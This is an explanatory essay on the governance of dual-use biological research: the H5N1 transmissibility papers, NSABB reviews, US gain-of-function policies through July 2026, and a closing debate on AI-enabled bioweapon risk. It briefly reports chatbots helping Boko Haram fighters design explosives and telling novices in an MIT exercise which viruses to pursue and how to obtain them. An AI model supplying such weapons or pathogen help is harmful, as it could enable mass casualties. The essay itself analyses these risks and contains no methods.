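After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens, and some security advisers wanted to control research results too. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts that George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, told biologists that their field had to "lose its innocence" about security. Poste and the policy analyst Gerald Epstein warned that if scientists didn't discuss controls themselves, others might impose harsher ones. The Homeland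 Security Act of 2002 required agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information, and biologists feared that officials would apply the phrase to basic science.

In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, responded with a voluntary statement. As *Dual dual-use research of concern* summarizes it, they insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. But they accepted that someone might misuse a paper, and agreed that editors should modify or refuse one if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. The editors kept the decision for themselves and gave little public explanation of how they would weigh the risk of an attack against the chance of a vaccine.

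The Fink report, published that October, tried to catch dangerous work before it reached an editor. It listed seven classes of "experiments of concern", which would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
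- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The report recommended that the committees already reviewing genetic-engineering projects also consider security, but it did not propose banning these experiments. The committees grew out of the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar, so its proposal largely extended a system scientists already ran.

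It also led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the board has 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and nonvoting members from 15 federal agencies. A transcript shows that the intelligence community had a representative at an early meeting (NSABB, 2005).

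In 2007 the board proposed a category for dual-use research of concern, or DURC. Almost any biology is dual-use in some sense, so the board limited the category to research that scientists could reasonably expect to produce something others could directly misapply. The scientist leading a project would make the first assessment, and the institution would review only the projects that scientists identified, which the board expected to be few. The White House had not formally responded when two papers on bird flu arrived in late 2011.

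### The first recommendation on H5N1

The H5N1 bird-flu virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo had each modified the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza. NIH had funded both studies. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta when he submitted his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

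Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that someone then showed the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to HHS, the federal health department. HHS then asked the board for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says instead that the journals' editors asked the board. Ehrlich's version fits better with the board's statement that the government asked for its advice.

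Twenty-two board members later explained their advice in an article that appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Sixteen listed a university or medical school as their affiliation. The others included people from GE Healthcare, a health foundation and the Battelle National Biodefense Institute. The group was mainly academic scientists, whom one might have expected to favor publication.

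Yet on December 20, 2011, NIH announced that the board had unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". They thought the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and exceeded the benefit. They compared the situation to Asilomar and to the choices physicists faced over nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

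The board had no legal power over the journals, and HHS passed on the board's advice as a request. The journals delayed publication while the government tried to arrange secure access for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for the details. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in some H5N1 research. They extended it to about a year.

### Why the board changed its advice

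In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including some involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction would not work, because nobody had a system for sending the details to the right laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some participants added that the methods were familiar enough for knowledgeable scientists to work out what was missing.

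Countries with infected birds also had a claim to the results, because researchers depend on them for virus samples. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO members had agreed to share both influenza viruses and the benefits of studying them. If American officials decided who could read the findings, those countries might have less reason to send samples, a risk the board later acknowledged.

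The board held another closed meeting on March 29 and 30. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and considered unpublished data on the virus. KFF Health News' *National Biosecurity Panel To Hold Closed-Door Meeting On Bird Flu Research* (2012) reported that the meeting would also include a classified briefing from the intelligence community. In its public reasons, the board did not describe what intelligence officials told it, so outsiders cannot judge how much the briefing affected the votes.

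This time the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They doubted that surveillance systems could soon make much use of the mutations, and feared that health agencies might focus on these mutations and miss others that mattered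 more in nature. The two sides therefore disagreed about what the experiment showed as well as how much risk to accept.

The reversal also had practical reasons. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would agree to distribute the details. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the government should never have funded the research, said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that much of the information was already public and that someone would probably leak the rest. Classifying the research was impractical because the scientists had done it openly, and Reagan's 1985 directive provided no option between classification and open publication.

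HHS accepted the new advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The US government could only advise the journals, whereas the Dutch government had invoked European export-control law over Fouchier's manuscript.

### Complaints about the process

One of the dissatisfied members was Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota. In a leaked letter, he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce a vote for publication. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported the charge in CIDRAP News, which was published by the university research center Osterholm directed. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official rejected the charge point by point,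 replying that Osterholm had misunderstood some matters and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

NIH had paid for the research and also planned the meeting at which the board would judge it, though neither letter establishes whether anyone meant to steer the vote. The director of the NIH institute that funded both studies was a nonvoting board member. Ehrlich did not accuse him of acting improperly, but she thought a funding agency had an inherent conflict of interest in such a case. She wanted a presidential commission with its own staff, budget and agenda, and she wanted to limit the funding agency's part in discussing research it had supported.

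Intelligence analysts had a different complaint. Kathleen Vogel, a Cornell researcher who studied the case in depth, found that key analysts could not see the manuscripts or follow the board's discussions. She wrote in *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (The World, 2016) that the board brought in the intelligence community only after making its first recommendation. A group of mostly academic scientists controlled the sensitive information in this case, whereas scientists usually complain that security agencies keep them out. Vogel thought the board had concentrated on narrow technical questions and needed people who understood terrorists' intentions and how hard it is to repeat an experiment from a paper.

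The secrecy also hurt the board. Ehrlich wrote that people who had not read the manuscripts criticized the board's reasoning, and some leaks misrepresented its discussions. Members had promised confidentiality, so they could not correct the errors.

### From publication to funding

At the end of the first day of the March meeting, the government issued a policy to catch such research earlier. That policy and three later ones relied mainly on the government's power to decide what it funds. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces how they changed.

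| Policy | Research covered | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Unclassified federal research on any of 15 pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven worrying effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same kinds of research at institutions that receive federal money | The institution, with the funding agency |
| 2017 | Projects likely to create an enhanced pathogen that spreads widely among people and causes serious disease | A panel above the funding agency |
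| 2024 | Both types, under broader definitions | The institution and agency, with higher review for potential pandemic pathogens |

The seven effects in the 2012 policy closely resemble the Fink report's classes. If an agency could not reduce a project's risk in other ways, it could classify the work, stop funding it or ask the scientists to redact their results. The policy would have covered the H5N1 studies, but Epstein points out that it set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for research with much smaller dangers.

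The 2017 policy set a higher standard after a pause in federal funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait). Reviewers had to consider whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic and whether scientists could answer the same question more safely. Epstein considers the first requirement the most important, because making a virus that would never arise on its own is dangerous and unlikely to help prevent a pandemic. The 2024 policy dropped that requirement, although a project's benefits still had to justify its risks.

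All four policies covered only research that had government support or was done at institutions that received it. None gave officials authority over a journal that wanted to publish privately funded work.

They also depended on local staff to recognize the research in question. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found its definitions unclear and expected institutions to interpret them differently. They also complained that the policy provided no money for the extra work. President Trump rescinded it by executive order in 2025.

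### The argument over self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation argue that only specialists can tell whether a result is new, whether someone could reproduce it and whether it would help a vaccine designer. An official without that knowledge might suppress a harmless paper and miss a dangerous one. The H5N1 case partly supports them, since the board's disagreement depended on technical details of the experiments.

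They also argue that control depends on scientists' cooperation. Scientists who fear censorship may stop reporting doubts, and those in other countries do not have to obey an American agency. The 2012 research pause, for example, was voluntary and applied to scientists in several countries regardless of who funded them, including some whom American funding rules could not have reached.

Critics reply that the scientists who paused their work could also decide when to resume it. During the pause, three leading bird-flu researchers publicly called for work to resume, and the group ended the pause in January 2013. Under the board's 2007 proposal, scientists would also have been the first to assess their own projects, even though a finding of concern could delay a paper or lose them a grant. Researchers at the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland proposed independent review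 by people with both scientific and security expertise.

The conflict of interest would matter less if someone else checked the work in time. Ehrlich thought NIH should have noticed the H5N1 research long before the papers were written, because it plainly fell within the Fink report's classes. By late 2011, even an impartial board would have had poor options, because the modified viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results in public. Lewis and colleagues add that a late public fight over suppressing a paper can itself draw attention to the danger.

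Rappert found that some of the strongest warnings against restricting science came from people with security backgrounds, and could not identify a coherent security community pressing for limits on publication. These positions therefore do not divide neatly between scientists and security officials.

### How rarely reviewers object

Journals have almost never refused a paper because of its potential for misuse. After the American Society for Microbiology adopted the 2003 guidelines, its journals sent only 3 of 16,000 sampled manuscripts for extra security review, according to figures Rappert collected. The publisher of *Nature* identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two grant applications for potential misuse between 2009 and early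 2014, but turned both down for poor scientific quality.

Papers that received closer scrutiny have usually been published too. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputed papers that reviewers eventually allowed, on the 1918 influenza virus, two bird-flu viruses and the synthesis of horsepox. It also notes that only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy for assessing dual-use risks.

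These figures are good evidence that security review has not obstructed publishing as much as some editors feared in 2003, but weak evidence that dangerous papers are rare. The rate would be low if most submissions had nothing to do with pathogens, but also if reviewers failed to recognize the dangerous ones. Rappert adds that reviewers usually assume research will bring benefits but demand proof of a specific danger. They also judge papers one at a time, so every paper in a long series may pass because each adds only a little to what scientists already know, even if the whole series makes an attack much easier.

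The figures also exclude what scientists withhold voluntarily. Some respondents to the 2007 survey of American life scientists had held back information this way, and the botulinum researchers did so with their toxin's sequence.

Funding reviews have been just as rare but more consequential. HHS reviewed four proposals in about seven years under its 2017 rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and refused the fourth. This suggests that reviewers can change a project more easily before it starts than after researchers have written a paper. But officials had already selected these four as especially worrying, so the outcomes are not directly comparable with those of ordinary journal submissions.

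Epstein doubts that those four were all the research the rules should have caught. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if most were right, HHS missed the great majority of these projects. An independent panel could help settle the question by rechecking a random sample of projects and papers that earlier reviewers passed.

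## Virologists and critics of gain-of-function research since COVID-19

By 2014 biologists were arguing over whether anyone should make viruses like the modified H5N1 strains at all. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Around the same time, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus.

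Eighteen scientists and policy experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group cited these accidents in a public statement in July. They asked researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. Hundreds more people signed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered within weeks that laboratories could do such work safely. Its members argued that the benefits of research often appear unexpectedly and years later, so estimates made beforehand are unreliable. They thought well-run laboratories and trained staff were better protection than limits on which kinds of experiments scientists may do.

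Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist in the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that this research would cause a pandemic. From the records of American high-containment laboratories, they estimated about a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected. Published models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one person infected with a readily spreading flu virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year a laboratory does this work. Since a severe pandemic could kill tens of millions of people or more, they put the average toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

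Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, replied that an average across many laboratories was a poor guide to his own, which vaccinated its staff and used several extra layers of protection. After allowing for each precaution, he calculated that an infection leading to further spread would happen less than once in billions of years.

Fouchier's figure depends on his assumption that the precautions would fail independently. A worker who is careless about one may be careless about the others, in which case multiplying the small probabilities makes the risk look far too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby's average probably overstates the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. Neither side had much data on accidents with modified flu viruses, because few laboratories had worked with them.

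In 2015, Lipsitch and Fouchier answered a shared set of questions, along with Paul Duprex, Michael Imperiale and David Relman, in the *Nature Reviews Microbiology* article "Gain-of-function experiments: time for a real debate". The defenders stressed that gain-of-function is a basic laboratory technique, and that the H5N1 work had shown that bird flu could adapt to mammals. The critics objected only to the few experiments likely to produce a virus that could spread among people, and thought safer methods could answer most of the same questions.

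In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause lasted until the government adopted stricter review rules in 2017.

### The virologists' case

COVID-19 turned this argument among specialists into a political dispute. Some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where Chinese scientists had studied bat coronaviruses partly with American money. They wanted to know whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research there. NIH officials used the narrow definition in federal policy and said it had not, while critics who used a broader definition said it had. Because the answer depended on the definition, each side could sincerely accuse the other of misleading the public.

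Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) set out the virologists' side in *Virology under the Microscope* as a new Congress convened that January. They offered to help with hearings but feared that some politicians would use the hearings to discredit the field and encourage an anti-science movement. They pointed out that virology had produced vaccines or antiviral drugs for 23 diseases, and that earlier coronavirus research had made the rapid response to COVID-19 possible.

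Goodrum and colleagues called the phrase "gain-of-function" inexact and said that the approach it describes is used in a large proportion of biological research. For example, scientists gave bacteria a new function by making them produce human insulin, and others modified a herpes virus to treat melanoma. Goodrum and colleagues also credited the approach with showing that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals and, years before COVID-19, that bat coronaviruses endangered people.

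They also said that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pandemic more likely, and that federal agencies, universities and most journals already reviewed the rare ones that could. They accepted that some experiments are too risky to do, but they wanted scientists with relevant expertise to make the decisions, with oversight from Congress, and they opposed writing restrictions into law.

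The insulin example is a good reason not to ban all gain-of-function research, but few of the scientific critics had proposed such a ban. The example has little bearing on whether to make a more transmissible flu virus. Goodrum and colleagues list 22 useful experiments, only two of which showed that a virus might threaten people. Another, meant to control mice by making them infertile with a modified mousepox virus, belonged to the same line of research that produced the vaccine-resistant mousepox of 2001. Goodrum and colleagues wrote that the benefits of the contested experiments "often far outweigh the theoretical risks", but they did not estimate either.

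### The critics' case

Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that risky gain-of-function research has fewer benefits than the 156 virologists implied. He also objected to how they discussed the origin of SARS-CoV-2. Goodrum and colleagues had written that most virologists were open-minded about the origin, that the evidence best supported transmission from animals, and that unfounded accusations would damage scientific partnerships with China. Bahry considered the origin unknown. He thought that scientists had played down the possibility of a laboratory accident too early and were now denying that they had done so, and that this gave the public less reason to trust them.

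This damage to trust did not depend on which explanation a person favored. One participant in an online discussion that year thought an animal origin slightly more likely, but said that nobody could credibly claim there was no evidence for a laboratory leak, and would not trust anyone who claimed this to judge the risks of pathogen research. Virologists saw people with no training in their field treat an unproven accusation as a reason to shut down their laboratories.

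Biosafety Now, a campaign group that scientists helped found in 2023, wants binding rules and a regulator that does not fund research. Its members argue that an accident with an enhanced virus could kill people all over the world who had no say in the experiment. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had criticized the H5N1 studies for years, writes weekly essays for the group. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) describes Fouchier and Kawaoka as turning bird flu into "a novel human pathogen". That goes beyond the evidence, because their viruses spread between ferrets and nobody knows how well they would spread between people.

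Wain-Hobson argues more generally that no list of forbidden experiments can anticipate everything biologists will invent. He therefore wants officials to judge each experiment by its possible outcome and to hold the lead scientist responsible. He also praised the Fink report of 2003, which he thought policymakers had neglected.

### What an official heard from scientists

In 2023 a US government employee who worked on oversight of dual-use research wrote advice, in a personal capacity, for effective altruists who wanted to enter the field. Over the previous three years, the employee said, biosafety staff and scientists who did this research had received death threats. Strangers had published their private details, and politicians had investigated them. Some were afraid to speak publicly. Staff at one institution would not put discussions in writing in case Congress called them to testify.

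This fear directly harms safety. The employee paraphrased people who had worked hard to persuade scientists to bring them uncertain or worrying results, and who felt the attacks were ruining that trust. The account is secondhand, and the employee did not say how many people had described such problems. But if it is even roughly right, officials may learn of a dangerous result later than they would have before the pandemic, or not learn of it at all.

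The employee also warned readers not to say "gain-of-function" to a virologist. Most virologists would reply that nearly all biomedical research adds or removes some function, which alone does not make it risky. Many already felt that security specialists wanted to take away their jobs, so they would hear the phrase as a sign of ignorance or hostility. The employee had once made a similar mistake by criticizing the government's dual-use "regulations" in front of someone who had written them, who pointed out that they were policies attached to funding, not legal regulations.

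The employee thought that stopping all such research would do more harm than good and that federal oversight was much stronger than outsiders believed, though some of the evidence was not public. Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that the proposed bans could be right even if virologists dislike them, because virologists want to continue their work and may not be experts in risk.

Another reader thought the rules were shockingly weak because most of them applied only to people who wanted federal money. Carmakers, banks and nuclear plants must obey safety laws regardless of who funds them. This reader suggested copying the rules against money laundering, under which a bank can be fined for failing to check its customers. Under this proposal, companies that sell laboratory equipment and chemicals would have to check whether a customer was doing dangerous experiments.

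A third reader objected that such a company would gain nothing from a successful experiment but could be punished for a bad one, so it would refuse to sell to these researchers and the rule would work as a ban. The second reader replied that banking rules also shut out some honest customers, and that governments accept this. The employee agreed that the United States needed legal regulation but thought that writing rules that did not drive scientists out of the field would require working with them for a long time.

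### The end of DEEP VZN

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) faced a related dispute over a program that would not have modified any viruses. In October 2021 it announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million search for unknown animal viruses, led by Washington State University. Scientists in up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. They expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses and then work out which ones most endangered people.

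Supporters reasoned that most pandemics begin when an animal virus infects a person. If health agencies knew in advance which viruses were dangerous, they could watch for them and start developing tests and vaccines. The countries involved would also gain trained staff and better laboratories. An earlier USAID program, PREDICT, had supported a laboratory in Bangkok that identified the first known COVID-19 case outside China in January 2020.

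Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who had advised people not to invent new pandemic threats, thought the program might help attackers more than defenders. He argued that thousands of people already had the skills to make a virus from synthetic DNA but did not know which natural viruses could start a pandemic, and that they would learn this from a public ranking. He expected little benefit for vaccines, because companies cannot show that a vaccine protects people from a virus that has not yet infected anyone.

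USAID answered that the program would not include gain-of-function research. This addressed the concern about enhanced viruses but not Esvelt's, which was about natural ones. Keeping the genomes private might have addressed his concern better, but the program's supporters wanted health agencies and scientists in many countries to use the results, and genomes shared with a dozen countries may not stay private.

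Some virologists doubted that surveys of wildlife viruses would work, a concern separate from deliberate misuse. In 2018 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that animals carry too many viruses, and scientists know too little about which can infect people, for such surveys to predict the next pandemic. They preferred monitoring people who live and work close to animals. The Bangkok case supports both their view and USAID's. The laboratory was useful because its staff could recognize an unfamiliar coronavirus in a sick traveler, which they could have done without a ranking of wildlife viruses.

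If Holmes and colleagues were right, the program could not justify even a small risk of misuse; otherwise, the balance depended on the number of capable attackers, which Esvelt could only estimate. Nobody had shown that PREDICT's data had been misused. The *BMJ* reported in September 2023 that USAID had quietly ended DEEP VZN after White House officials and members of Congress raised safety concerns. USAID gave little public explanation, so it is hard to tell whether fear of misuse or doubts about the benefits mattered more.

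Because of the dispute, some effective altruists also concluded that argument alone would not change virologists' minds. One participant in an online discussion of such projects expected senior scientists to resist, because openness helps academics advance their careers and win funding. This person suggested training a new generation of scientists with different habits and, until then, reducing the risks in ways that did not require the older scientists' agreement.

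### The executive order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump acted without that agreement and signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such research elsewhere at least until the White House science office wrote a new policy, due in 120 days.

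NIH had to apply the order before that policy existed. In its *Implementation Update* (2025) of May 7, NIH asked everyone it funded to look for projects that might qualify. A second notice followed on June 18. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would now end support for the foreign projects and suspend the rest, including collaborations that received no money. According to NIH's *News & Announcements* (2025), scientists and universities had until June 30, less than two weeks after the second notice, to finish reviewing their work.

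NIH then suspended more than 40 awards, and a senior NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. The order's definition covered experiments that make a microbe resistant to a useful drug, which may explain why so many were on tuberculosis. Researchers sometimes breed resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises and which drugs might overcome it.

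Most critics of gain-of-function work had not been worried about tuberculosis research. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations to protest the suspensions. It warned that they were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests and included research "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM, 2025). The suspensions are the best evidence virologists have for their prediction that a broad definition would stop useful research.

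### The policy of July 2026

The White House missed its deadline for the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) by more than ten months. The policy, dated July 20, replaced the 2024 policy and the three before it, and divides the research it covers into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
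| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that could potentially produce one of those outcomes and such harm | Allowed only if a national review panel finds that it does not belong in the first category |
| Work in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other work that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after officials assess the threat and the institution |

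Most of the seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine, come from the Fink report. A newer one is recreating an extinct or eradicated organism. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. This policy applies to any biological agent that could cause harm, whereas the 2012 policy applied to only 15 pathogens and toxins.

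Wain-Hobson welcomed the lack of a list because he thought case-by-case judgment suited a field that keeps changing. But it also leaves scientists less sure how the policy applies to their work. A project has the "potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not say how much more likely it must be to count as a "substantial risk". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) pointed out that institutions will need a defensible way to distinguish the two, because only one is eligible for funding.

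The policy also includes an information hazard among the serious consequences that can put a project in these categories, so reviewers could in principle object to what an attacker could learn from an experiment, even if the microbe never left the laboratory. Scientists may have to warn a journal before submitting a paper, but the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter reviews. Work done purely on a computer is generally exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply if a scientist wants to build something designed on a computer.

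The lead scientist still makes the first assessment, as the advisory board had proposed in 2007, but must now attest to it in writing. The university and then the funding agency check the assessment, and the national panel advises on doubtful cases. Each year the panel may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists reported no concern, which could show how much dangerous research earlier reviewers missed. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can contribute to the panel's reviews from the start, which analysts could not do in the H5N1 case.

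The panel, called the "independent third-party review body", is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up and receive its recommendations, and its members include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the panel is still not the separate regulator that Biosafety Now wants.

Scientists who discover that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize or report it can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties give scientists a strong reason to look for problems, and may lead them to send the panel many harmless projects as a precaution. They could also discourage the early, informal conversations that oversight staff had tried to promote, because a scientist who is unsure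 now has much more to lose by saying so.

Each side reacted much as it had in 2014. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a policy that the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The microbiology society said that stopping some of the categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safe facilities and training instead, which was also the position of Scientists for Science.

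NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the suspended projects would stay paused until agencies had issued their own guidance and the review panel existed. The panel was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027. Universities have until January to set up their own review committees. NIH has also drafted a separate biosafety policy, which would cover all biological hazards while removing red tape for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment*.

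Privately funded research remains the largest gap. Universities that take federal life-science money must report any such projects to the government each year, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere in the United States would require a new law. Virologists opposed such a law in 2023, and campaigners still want one.

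## Are warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons exaggerated?

Some philosophers and AI researchers say that warnings about AI helping someone build a biological weapon are exaggerated, much as virologists complained that their critics exaggerated the danger of ordinary experiments. These skeptics argue that the warnings rest on weak studies, ignore how difficult laboratory work is, and help companies that sell closed models. The people giving the warnings reply that skeptics assume good intentions and judge the danger by outdated models.

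### Thorstad's reply to Ord

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, estimated a 1-in-30 chance that an engineered pandemic will kill everyone or destroy civilization beyond recovery by 2100. He put the chance for natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000.

In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) found few reasons in Ord's chapter to believe the 1-in-30 estimate. Ord listed dangerous pathogens that had escaped from laboratories, but Thorstad replied that nobody thinks a pandemic like the one in 1918 has a 1-in-30 chance of ending civilization. Ord also described the Soviet bioweapons program's thousands of scientists and tons of stockpiled smallpox, but not its failures. Thorstad quoted a specialist who judged that in 20 years the program had never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

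Ord also worried that biotechnology is becoming easy enough for many more people to use. He asked what would happen once those people included members of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thorstad replied that raising this question was not an argument, and that Ord still had to show that such a group would soon be able to end civilization. Thorstad also denied that Aum Shinrikyo had ever wanted to end civilization.

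One reader objected that Thorstad was judging the biology of 2085 by the amateur biology of 2023, and that nobody can have evidence from 2085. Another replied that people can still extrapolate from trends, such as the number of laboratory accidents, and that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve.

The objection explains why good evidence is scarce, but it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 300, so Thorstad's criticism of the number is persuasive. His argument is less relevant to AI because Ord's estimate covers every kind of engineered pandemic, including laboratory accidents and state weapons. An attack could also kill millions of people without ending civilization, and AI executives now warn about attacks on that scale.

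### Why AI companies and biosecurity staff are worried

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about AI-assisted bioweapons for years. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He feared that many such people might exist, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one would eventually use it.

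Skeptics answer that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. But Amodei is worried about people without that training. If attacks are rare because few people have both the skill and the wish to kill, the good behavior of trained biologists is a poor guide to what others would do with the same skill.

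The historical record can't show whether these warnings are exaggerated. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether would-be attackers lack knowledge or something else.

There is some evidence that violent groups will use chatbots when they can. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram fighters who used several chatbots, partly to design explosives. This shows that the fighters were willing to ask AI for help with weapons, though it doesn't show the same for biological weapons.

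In that report, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thought a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had not agreed on the level of risk but that they and policymakers were unprepared. Relman's warning is easier to defend, because a country can be unprepared for a threat even if nobody knows how likely it is.

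In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) had started a bioweapons project on its own, but described the future risk as serious.

OpenAI argues that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be. This is a sensible policy for a danger that could kill millions, but it is not evidence of how much any particular model would help an attacker. Researchers have been trying to measure that since 2023.

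### The studies of 2023 and 2024

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a beginner cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several viruses and explained how scientists obtain and make them. Kevin Esvelt and his coauthors concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

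They also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through causing a pandemic, and they called the exercise qualitative, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Its main weakness was that it had no comparison group using only the internet. The participants might have found the same information with a search engine, so the exercise could not show that chatbots gave them any extra help.

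The online essay *Propaganda or Science* checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper that favored banning powerful open models. Some of the evidence came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. According to the essay, the rest depended on a single experiment without a control group.

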